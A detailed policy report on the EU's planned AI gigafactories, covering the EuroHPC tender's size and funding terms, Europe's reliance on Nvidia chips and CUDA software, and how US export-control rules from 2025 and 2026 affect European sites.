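# EU AI gigafactories, dependence on Nvidia chips and US export controls

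## What the gigafactories are and why their chips are American

"AI gigafactory" is the European Union's term for a very large computing site for training and running artificial intelligence models. Private companies build and operate it, and public bodies buy part of its computing time. The EU plans up to seven. The tender to select the builders is run by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with its participating states. One declared purpose is sovereignty, which EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) define as the Union's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" of the sites. But the processors in the gigafactories will come almost entirely from American companies.

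### From announcement to tender

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, announced the gigafactory plan in Paris in February 2025. She proposed a €20 billion fund for sites with about 100,000 of the newest AI chips each, roughly four times as many as in the AI factories then in preparation. AI factories are smaller sites around public supercomputers, and EuroHPC JU now oversees 19 of them. Vienna, Prague and the Catalan town of Móra la Nova were among the places that soon offered to host a gigafactory, according to BeBeez's *Cities across Europe line up to host EU's AI 'gigafactories'* (2025). By September von der Leyen was calling the private sector's response "overwhelming".

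The plan was for five sites in December 2025, when the Commission and the European Investment Bank signed a memorandum on financing, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories' reality*. Council Regulation 2026/150 provided the legal basis in January 2026 by extending EuroHPC JU's mandate to gigafactories. It let the public side support them either by contributing directly to the investment or by promising to buy computing time, as the digital policy group Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The tender of 30 July 2026 uses the second option, and by then the plan had grown to seven sites.

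### How large a site must be

EuroHPC JU divided the tender into two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large ones. Consortia in both lots build in two phases. In Phase 1, they must open an initial installation within 18 months of the contract. In Phase 2, they have up to 12 months to expand it to full size once new EU money becomes available.

| Terms per site | Lot 1 (up to four sites) | Lot 2 (up to three sites) |
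|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 minimum, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum, running total | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, Phase 2 (not yet secured) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power for computing at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The two rows of chip counts explain why accounts of the plan differ. In June 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) presented 25,000 and 40,000 to industry as minimums for the first phase. At the end of July, Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gave 75,000 and 100,000 per site. The smaller figures are what a site needs when it opens, and the larger ones are its total after expansion.

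Gigafactory capacity is measured against JUPITER, an existing supercomputer in Germany and the most powerful of the AI factories. EuroHPC JU puts JUPITER's capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, and a full gigafactory must have three to four times that. A medium-sized site in its first phase will be about as large as JUPITER.

None of these figures counts physical chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. EuroHPC JU gives every model of chip an index score and multiplies the number of chips by it. The score starts from the number formats in which AI models calculate, from 32 bits per number down to 4. For each format *p* the formula is

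P[p] = 1 / ( 1/(I[p] × BW/f) + 1/C[p] )

where C[p] is the chip's sustained speed in that format, BW is the bandwidth of its memory, I[p] is the number of operations per byte that the chip fetches, and f is a fixed efficiency factor of 0.001. The result always lies below the smaller of the two terms, so fast arithmetic cannot make up for slow memory. EuroHPC JU then weights the formats (5% for 32-bit, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit), adds them up and divides by the H100's total of 501.08.

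The H100 scores zero on that part because it has no 4-bit mode, which helps to explain why newer chips score so much higher. Each processor in Nvidia's GB300 rack system scores 4.55, and each one in the newer Vera Rubin system scores 7.26. A large site could reach its final minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 13,800 Vera Rubin processors, and a medium-sized site could open with fewer than 3,500. The tender's minimum is therefore lower than von der Leyen's 100,000, which referred to actual chips of the newest generation. Bidders may build more than the minimum, and in Lot 2 they earn extra points for scale up to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

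### Money and timetable

EuroHPC JU and the participating states commit to buying a share of each site's computing time, which they pay for in instalments over five years from the site's opening. About half of this time goes to managed platforms on which researchers and companies develop models, and the rest to ready-made AI services for public administrations and small firms. The consortium finances construction and operation and sells the remaining capacity commercially, possibly to hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest cloud computing services. The public advance purchase is meant to reduce the risk for private investors.

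The EU may pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. That cost includes accelerators, storage, networking, racks and their cooling, and software, but not the building or running costs. Participating states must at least match the EU's share, which brings the public total to about a third.

If all seven sites reach full size, the EU could spend up to €5 billion and the member states could spend the same amount. EuroHPC JU also expects more than €20 billion of private investment, which brings the total to the €30 billion reported in headlines. Only €1 billion of the EU's share, for Phase 1, comes from the current budget, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* on the day of the launch. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states have not yet agreed on.

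The 17% ceiling also makes the largest amounts of EU funding hard to get. EuroHPC JU estimates that a site will cost €4–5 billion or more. Even if a consortium spent all of that on computing equipment, the ceiling would limit EU funding to €680–850 million. To get the full €1 billion available in Lot 2, it would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment.

The timetable has already slipped. Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no offers had come in. The lack of offers alone proves little, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit at the last moment. National budgets look like the more serious obstacle. States have to make their provisional pledges firm six weeks before bidding closes. On 5 November, EuroHPC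 JU postponed the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed time to complete their budgetary procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidding for Lot 2 still closed on 3 December 2026.

Each state supports only one lot. In July Agence Europe named Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as the participating countries in Lot 1, with eight others contributing. That leaves Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, of the 18 states that have signed the joint procurement agreement, for the large sites. Spain's candidate brings together the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI firm Multiverse Computing, the state technology fund SETT and the Catalan government. In late September Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría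 europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. A Nordic-Baltic group has until February if the July allocation still holds. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists its members as Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage maker Skeleton. They would spread their capacity over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

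EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027. A consortium that then used its full 18 months would open its gigafactory in the second half of 2028.

### The accelerators and their makers

Most of a gigafactory's computing equipment houses, supplies and connects accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. This arithmetic is mainly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. The multiplications hardly depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once, while an ordinary computer's central processor handles only a few at a time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games. Google designed an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), specifically for AI. Large models need more than one chip, so manufacturers also sell whole racks. Nvidia's NVL72 systems,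 for instance, connect 72 GPUs closely enough for them to work almost as one.

Most companies that design these chips, including Nvidia and AMD, both based in California, leave production to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The fast memory next to the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Europe's strength is further up the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the circuits. No European company yet sells an accelerator comparable to Nvidia's or AMD's in large numbers.

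Nvidia is the largest seller, and the tender reflects its lead by using an Nvidia chip as the unit of capacity. EuroHPC JU published index scores for 11 accelerators, of which eight are Nvidia's, two are AMD's and one is Google's. The list does not measure sales, and bidders may propose other chips if they calculate the score themselves, but EuroHPC JU evidently expects to see these products. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, its programming platform, which underlies much AI software and runs only on Nvidia chips. The index does not capture this advantage because it uses only hardware specifications.

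*AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a set of Commission slides for a July 2026 workshop, estimates Europe's dependence on AI technology from outside the EU at "~100%". Ceccarelli, who coordinates microelectronics strategy in the Commission's digital department, wrote that a few non-EU companies supply practically all the AI processors, racks and complete systems that European data centres use. The figure is round, has no published method and was used to introduce a funding programme for European chips, so it is only a rough estimate. It is still hard to dispute, because the tender's own list contains no European product. The Commission's usual figure for digital products, services and infrastructure in general is over 80%.

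The tender rules largely leave this situation unchanged. Consortia may buy from "any hardware providers in Europe or likeminded countries", according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, which also says the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The list of countries whose companies may take part in the tender includes the United States but not China. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European hardware by Phase 2 if they judge it mature and competitive enough, but does not require it. It goes further on software, expecting a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs within four years of opening.

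European chips can still earn a bidder points, but not many. The criterion for EU technology and strategic autonomy is worth 12 of the 100 points for quality, and hardware is one of several items in it. Evaluators look at reliance on a single vendor and compliance with export controls under the criterion for supply chain security, which is worth about three points.

### Two kinds of dependence

"Dependence on American chips" can mean supplier dependence or jurisdiction dependence. Supplier dependence is reliance on one company, which can raise its prices, serve other customers first or tie buyers to its software. A buyer can reduce it by switching to a competitor or splitting its orders. Jurisdiction dependence is reliance on products that one government can restrict. Switching suppliers does not end it if the new supplier is under the same law as the old one.

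Most of the tender's sovereignty rules concern how the sites are run. An EU-controlled company must lead each consortium, the sites must be in the EU, and operational data must stay there. These rules don't change who has a say over the supply of processors. The published scores suggest that consortia could depend less on Nvidia, because AMD's MI455X scores 6.80, close to the 7.26 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. If AMD's software proved good enough, a consortium could build a gigafactory without Nvidia accelerators and gain bargaining power, but it would still need the US government to allow the chips to be exported.

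## What US export controls have meant for EU countries

The US government can restrict the sale of an accelerator to a European data centre even if the chip never enters the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods with both civilian and military uses. Sellers need a licence from BIS to export some items to some destinations. The regulations also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have divided the EU's member states into two classes of customer. It dropped the rule before companies had to comply, but one part is still in force.

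### How the law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, so finished servers can go straight from Asia to Europe without passing through the United States. US regulations can still apply to them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if certain American technology or software directly produced it, or if it came from a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of American technology. Practically every advanced accelerator meets this condition, because chip designers use American design software and TSMC uses American production equipment. The rule applies regardless of the designer's nationality, so a European accelerator made by TSMC would also be covered if it were powerful enough.

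An item can be subject to US regulations without needing a licence. The foreign direct product rule determines only whether US law applies, while other provisions determine which destinations and customers require a licence. For advanced chips, the rule used to cover only shipments to certain groups of countries that the US government considered a security concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this coverage to shipments worldwide.

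Whether a chip is powerful enough depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which explains the factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. A chip that works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

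The main threshold for control is 4,800 TPP, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (600 × 8). An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives it roughly 15,800 TPP, more than three times the threshold. A site's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP. Unlike the index that EuroHPC JU uses for the gigafactories, TPP doesn't include memory, so newer chips rate differently on the two measures. The examples below therefore assume a site built from actual H100s.

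### Three tiers of countries

BIS had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. By the end of 2024 it was concerned that Chinese companies were getting around the controls, reportedly by using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where the controls didn't apply. It argued that chips could still be stolen or diverted even if the buyer was trustworthy and in an allied country. It worried most about large clusters, because they can train models that might help with weapons development or cyberattacks. BIS also wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, but it accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless reliable foreign buyers could obtain chips in large quantities.

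Its solution was to require a licence for every destination in the world and then to grant exceptions according to the country. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, ten of them in the EU: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS would normally refuse licences for them. Everyone else was in the middle. That group included the other 17 EU states: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. (Cyprus is usually counted here, although long-standing US limits on arms sales to the island made its position less clear.)

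To be in the top tier, a country needed safeguards against the diversion of technology and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. The rule contains no assessment of individual countries, so it does not explain why Spain qualified and Portugal, also a member of the EU and NATO, did not.

A buyer in the middle tier had several ways to obtain chips, each with its own limit:

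| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company and country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
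| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, during 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total in any one such country | depends on the company |

The country cap applied to all buyers together, from universities to cloud companies, and BIS would refuse further applications once licences had used it up. Chips bought by "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance, did not count towards the cap. Companies from the middle tier could apply for national status, which covered a single country. Universal status let a company build in many countries, but only companies headquartered in the top tier were eligible. Companies with this status could place at most a quarter of their AI computing power outside that tier, and American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

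BIS set the limits for national validated users about 12 months, or one model generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A middle-tier company could therefore add computing power every year, but the limits were designed to keep it behind the frontier.

### A site in Poland and a site in France

A Polish company that wanted to install 100,000 H100s near Warsaw could not have done so with ordinary licences, even if nobody else in the country had bought any chips. Those H100s add up to about 1.58 billion TPP, twice Poland's cap. The medium-sized gigafactories that Poland has since signed up for would have had the same problem. The first 25,000 H100s would have used half the cap, and the full 75,000 would have exceeded it by half.

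The company could still have built the site as a national validated end user. That status allowed about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. For Poland, the AI Diffusion Rule was thus a permission system rather than a ban, but the conditions were demanding. The company had to meet US federal security standards, vet its staff, remove advanced Chinese chips and network equipment from its supply chain, and report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year. National status also required an arrangement between the Polish and US governments, and BIS could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement.

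Validated users also needed further authorisation to train the most advanced closed models outside the top tier. These were models with unpublished weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) that had taken at least 10^26 computing operations and were more capable than the best openly published model. Open models were exempt, so a developer could have trained a very large model at a Polish site without this authorisation if it planned to publish the weights.

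A foreign company with universal status could also have built the Warsaw site, but it could have put at most 7% of its computing power in Poland, so it would have needed the equivalent of more than 1.4 million H100s worldwide. Hyperscalers operate at that scale, so the rule gave the largest American cloud companies an advantage over a European newcomer building in Warsaw.

A French company building the same site near Paris would have faced no cap and needed no licence. It would have had to sign a one-time certificate, which the seller would have passed on to BIS for purchases of 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s) or more. The certificate would have committed the company to getting BIS's approval before passing its chips on to companies from outside the top tier, or renting them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. A Czech developer would therefore have needed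 BIS's approval to train such a model in a French data centre.

To qualify for the exemption, a site had to be in a top-tier country, and the chips' owner and its ultimate parent company had to be from one too. A Polish-owned site in France would have needed a licence, though BIS would normally have granted it. Within a group like the Nordic-Baltic consortium, sites in Finland and Sweden would have faced different rules from those in Estonia and Latvia.

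### Europe's objections and the end of the rule

The Commission responded on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the rule. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and their companies. They argued that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy advanced chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Politicians in Poland, which had just taken over the presidency of the Council of the EU, objected that the rule gave a close military ally a lower rank.

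The rule also raised concerns about Europe's public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU had selected the first seven AI factories a month earlier, and two of them were in Greece and Luxembourg, both middle-tier states. A machine with 24,000 H100s, about the capacity of Germany's JUPITER, would have taken up nearly half of either country's cap. Because EuroHPC JU has its seat in Luxembourg, the rule as worded would have required it to obtain licences even for chips it owned in Germany, although BIS would normally have granted the licences.

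None of this took effect, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The new Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The European objections were part of that pressure, but American companies that stood to lose sales also protested, so it is hard to say how much the EU's arguments achieved.

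The US government then turned to promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to support the sale of complete American AI packages abroad, from chips to models. A few weeks later, the EU said in its trade deal with the United States that it intended to buy American AI chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also eased the review of some chip sales to China.

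BIS had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but no new worldwide system of tiers and caps followed. The old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts were still valid. EU countries could buy chips freely in that period because the US government chose not to apply the rule.

The US has also applied export controls to AI models. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used them on 12 June 2026 to make the US company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A complete withdrawal would have cut off users in the EU as well.

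### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. France and Poland now have the same status, and ordinary shipments of accelerators to either country need no licence. But the new rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, so advanced chips in Europe remain subject to US regulations, and BIS can require licences for more countries without first extending its jurisdiction. BIS used the new rule to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The rule took effect on publication, and the public comment period began only then.

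The US rule on remote access to computing power is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use controlled chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not import them. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as closing this gap, while repeating that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s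 remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened before in their experience. European buyers who want to anticipate US policy therefore have to watch more than one part of the government.

The rule requires a licence if the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s, or less than 0.8% of the chips at a site with 100,000.

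Most of a gigafactory's public customers will raise no questions under this rule, but the consortium's commercial customers might, because European companies can have Chinese owners. Volvo Cars, for example, has its headquarters in Gothenburg but is controlled by the Chinese group Geely. If a site rented 500 H100s to a Chinese cloud company and 300 to a Chinese-owned carmaker in Europe, it would provide about 12.7 million TPP, which would exceed the limit if the two contracts count together.

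A European operator therefore has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and keep a running total of what it provides to customers with parent companies in the listed countries. Suppliers will probably ask for assurances before they ship. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as also covering changes of use after delivery, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that share their workload over a network can count as one, so an operator with sites in several countries may have only one allowance of 12 million TPP for all of them. Operators that already exceeded the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service.

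For a gigafactory, this mostly means paperwork and lost Chinese business, and it is far milder than the 2025 caps. But it still gives the US government a say in whom a European operator may serve. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A site built for European customers would easily meet that condition, but it would be accepting terms from its supplier as well as from the US government.

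## The case that the gigafactories deepen dependence

A gigafactory could be located in the EU and run by a European operator but still rely on American companies for chips, software and perhaps much of its revenue. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), written for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, makes the fullest version of this case and focuses mainly on Nvidia. Open Future has written mainly about who will rent the capacity. Articles in the journal Internet Policy Review and the online magazine Tech Policy Press have examined how fast chips age and what the plan means for Europe's own chip industry. The critics can document today's market and the wording of the tender, but their claims about how the sites will turn out are forecasts because no gigafactory is running yet.

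### How much of the money goes to Nvidia

Chips will probably take up a large part of the gigafactories' budget, according to the researcher Leevi Saari. *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026), which reports this view from an expert roundtable in Amsterdam, gives no figure. Nvidia does not publish a price list for its rack systems, and large buyers negotiate, so any estimate has to assume a price. The table uses two prices, €50,000 and €100,000 per processor, both including the processor's share of the rack.

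| Large site (Lot 2) | Processors | Cost at €50,000 each | Cost at €100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, Vera Rubin | 13,800 | €0.7 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Minimum size, GB300 | 22,000 | €1.1 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Size with full marks for scale, Vera Rubin | 27,500 | €1.4 billion | €2.8 billion |
| Size with full marks for scale, GB300 | 44,000 | €2.2 billion | €4.4 billion |

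On these assumptions, Nvidia's processors would account for between a seventh and just over half of the budget for a minimum-size site costing €4–5 billion. The share could be far higher for a site twice that size, though the total cost would probably rise too.

The tender's figures suggest that sites will be larger than the minimum. To receive the full €200 million of EU money in Phase 1, a large site must spend about €1.18 billion on computing equipment. Divided among the minimum of about 8,800 GB300 processors for that phase, this is €134,000 per processor, including storage, networking and cooling. A large site must also provide 150 megawatts of power. EuroHPC JU lists AMD's MI455X at 2,500 watts, so the 14,700 chips needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw only about 37 megawatts. Even with a generous allowance for other equipment, an operator that uses its full power supply will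 buy many more chips than the tender requires.

Saari's prediction therefore looks sound for a site built to its full power, but weaker for one built only to the minimum. Nvidia would pay some of the money to TSMC and the memory makers, but it also sells networking equipment and software, which the table leaves out.

The gigafactories are also only part of Europe's spending on American chips. In its 2025 trade deal, the EU declared that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth, according to *Trapped in the Chip War*, an article on the Polish defence news site Defence24. That is more than the roughly €30 billion that all seven sites are expected to cost, including buildings.

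*The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) describes a "demand trap". The Commission wants to use public purchasing to encourage chipmaking in Europe. It expects Europe's share of world production to reach about 11.7%, against a target of 20% by 2030. Yet the AI sites the EU is promoting will send their orders to American designers and Asian factories. European chipmakers lose little in Phase 1, since none of them could fill the orders. The damage would come later, if a competitive European chip appeared and the sites found it too expensive to switch.

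### Why leaving CUDA is expensive

Developers usually write AI models in an open-source framework such as PyTorch, which works with chips from several makers, but the dependence on Nvidia starts in the software beneath it. PyTorch passes each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a library of ready-made routines. On Nvidia chips, this is usually one of Nvidia's own CUDA libraries, tuned for each generation of hardware. If no routine is fast enough, engineers write one in CUDA. Moving this code to another maker's chip means translating it, retuning it for speed and checking that the model still gives the same results.

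Networking makes it even harder to switch from Nvidia. A large model runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Inside an NVL72 rack, the chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and between racks they often use network equipment that Nvidia also sells. Nvidia's communication software plans the traffic around both. An operator switching to AMD therefore has to replace whole racks, not just the processors, and perhaps some of the network as well, and then tune the traffic again.

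Management software assigns customers' jobs to processors and restarts them when hardware fails. Nvidia sells this software too, and there are open-source alternatives such as Kubernetes and Slurm. But an operator that has built its billing, monitoring and staff training around Nvidia's tools must redo all three if it switches.

Customers would bear much of the cost of switching from Nvidia, because they have years of CUDA code and would have to pay to port it before they could start work at a site with other chips. Nvidia has strengthened this tie by investing in European AI companies, including Mistral in France and Black Forest Labs in Germany. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) describes how Nvidia also helps European model builders adapt their models to its hardware. These companies are potential gigafactory customers.

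Almost exclusive reliance on Nvidia chips "wouldn't be fatal" to sovereignty, according to Kyosovska and Renda in CEPS's *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), but only if users fully control the orchestration, meaning the software that allocates work to the chips. Nvidia's CUDA software may prevent this because it sits between the chips and the development of models. CUDA could become the industry standard and give Nvidia control over the software above it, or Nvidia could open CUDA to competitors but arrange things so that only its own chips reach full speed. Kyosovska and Renda compared this with the 1990s, when Microsoft's operating system came to control the personal computer market that IBM had led, though they did not claim that CUDA will repeat that history. They argued that the EU should set conditions before it buys, but admitted that its bargaining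 position is very weak because it has virtually no alternative to non-European chips.

The tender partly meets CEPS's condition. The European-controlled software expected within four years could cover orchestration and model management tools, but the description doesn't call for a replacement for CUDA. A site could therefore control how it allocates work and still depend on code that runs only on Nvidia chips. The scoring also gives bidders little incentive to reduce that dependence. Performance on standard AI speed tests is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, and good results depend on well-tuned software, where Nvidia is ahead. Supply chain security is worth about half as much, and bidders can earn credit for it with letters of intent from major global suppliers.

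Europe already has evidence that leaving CUDA is possible. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland has about 12,000 AMD processors, and Hunter in Stuttgart also uses AMD. Both run on ROCm, AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA. Kyosovska and Renda suggested that a gigafactory could use 80% Nvidia chips and 20% from AMD or Cerebras, another American designer, with Kubernetes distributing the jobs. They overstated the rivals' compatibility with CUDA, because engineers still have to test and tune the code that AMD's tools translate. Still, a site that already runs a fifth of its work on AMD has trained staff and tested software, which make AMD a credible alternative when the site next negotiates with Nvidia.

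How hard it is to switch chips also depends on the customer. Between 40% and 50% of the computing time that public bodies initially buy is for ready-made AI services, whose users send a document or a question and get an answer without working with CUDA. The operator could move such a service to other chips without customers having to rewrite any code. Lock-in is strongest for companies and researchers who train their own models with custom code. Open software can reduce both groups' dependence on Nvidia, but not their dependence on US jurisdiction, because AMD, Cerebras and Google are also American.

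### Buying again every few years

Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou warned that chips bought for the gigafactories could be out of date before the sites open in 2028. The tender reduces that risk because it calls for the latest generation of chips, gives extra credit for them, and lets a consortium place its orders after it wins, although the chips will still age after that.

By EuroHPC JU's index, a site full of H100s needs about seven times as many processors as one with Vera Rubins for the same capacity, and much more space and power. At some point, its customers can get the same work done more cheaply elsewhere. The critics give no measured lifetimes for the chips, and operators can keep older ones for less demanding work. Still, bidders must submit a five-year cost calculation that includes an eventual hardware refresh or site closure, so the organisers themselves expect obsolescence to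 become an issue.

The seven sites' combined minimum capacity is 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 83,000 Vera Rubin processors. Replacing these processors once would cost €4–8 billion at the two prices assumed above. The public funding on offer covers computing time over five years, with no commitment to fund later generations of processors. Operators would have to buy the next generation out of their revenue, probably from the same few suppliers.

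Price increases are a risk even before that. Bidders commit to a price for Phase 1, and EuroHPC JU wants Phase 2 to cost no more per unit of performance, apart from adjustments by fixed indexes. If Nvidia raised its prices faster than those indexes allow, the operator would have to pay the difference.

Changing supplier costs least during a hardware refresh, because the operator is replacing the hardware anyway and can keep the building, the grid connection and part of the cooling. Whether it can switch depends on the software choices it made years earlier. Kyosovska and Renda raised a harder case, in which Chinese chips become the better product. A European site could not easily add them to its Nvidia machines, because US law bars American suppliers from helping to integrate blacklisted Chinese chips, and the two software systems cannot share a task.

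They also questioned whether GPUs will remain the best technology, and called for investment in neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells signal and use much less energy. The tender leaves little room for such chips because its index gives credit only for speed in the number formats that today's accelerators use. A chip that computes differently could score close to zero, however useful it was. EuroHPC JU can rewrite the index for a later tender, but this one favours the technology in which Nvidia leads.

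### Hyperscalers as anchor customers

The tender lets consortia sign up hyperscalers as anchor customers for the capacity that public bodies do not buy. Anchor customers are large buyers whose long contracts make the investment safer. Hyperscalers may run their share of the site themselves, and their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". A hyperscaler could therefore rent part of a gigafactory and sell cloud services from it much as it does from its own data centres.

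According to Open Future, the plan's central contradiction is that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable are likely to be the same ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The existing market supports this. In an impact assessment for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission found that operators often lease new data centre space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner. Soares reported that in Sines, Portugal, the cloud company Nscale is installing more than 12,600 Nvidia processors for Microsoft and plans to expand to over 66,000 from 2027.

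European demand may be too small to fill the gigafactories. Europe has few AI developers that could occupy a whole site, so Open Future considers a broad mix of smaller customers more realistic. But Kyosovska and Renda cite figures showing that only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024. The market is changing fast, and demand in 2028 could be very different. If demand falls short, Open Future expects operators to lease capacity to big technology companies. Public money would then in effect subsidise those companies' computing costs.

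Some of the tender's rules address this criticism. In March 2026, before the tender opened, the European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) warned in a letter against letting non-European hyperscalers dominate the consortia or letting publicly funded capacity flow back to them. The final rules require an EU-controlled company to lead each consortium and reserve the computing time that public bodies buy for public-interest users. Hyperscalers, like everyone else at the site, must screen their end users, and a public oversight body must approve contracts with non-EU customers that raise security or autonomy concerns. Bidders also need a plan with deadlines for widening their customer base.

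A guaranteed public customer would still indirectly subsidise the part of the site that a hyperscaler rents, because it lowers the risk of the whole site and can make that part cheaper to finance. Nobody yet knows how large that part will be, because EuroHPC JU has not chosen any consortium. A site that rented a tenth of its capacity to Microsoft would be a European facility with one big American client, but a site that rented out two thirds would depend on American companies for its income as well as its chips. The client could also leave when the contract ended.

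### What a US cut-off would do to a running site

Kyosovska and Renda wrote that a sudden loss of advanced Nvidia chips "would cripple Europe". They proposed testing technological sovereignty by whether a system can keep operating once it is disconnected from its supplier. A gigafactory would probably pass that test at first, because a ban on new supplies would not remove the chips already installed, and then do worse each year.

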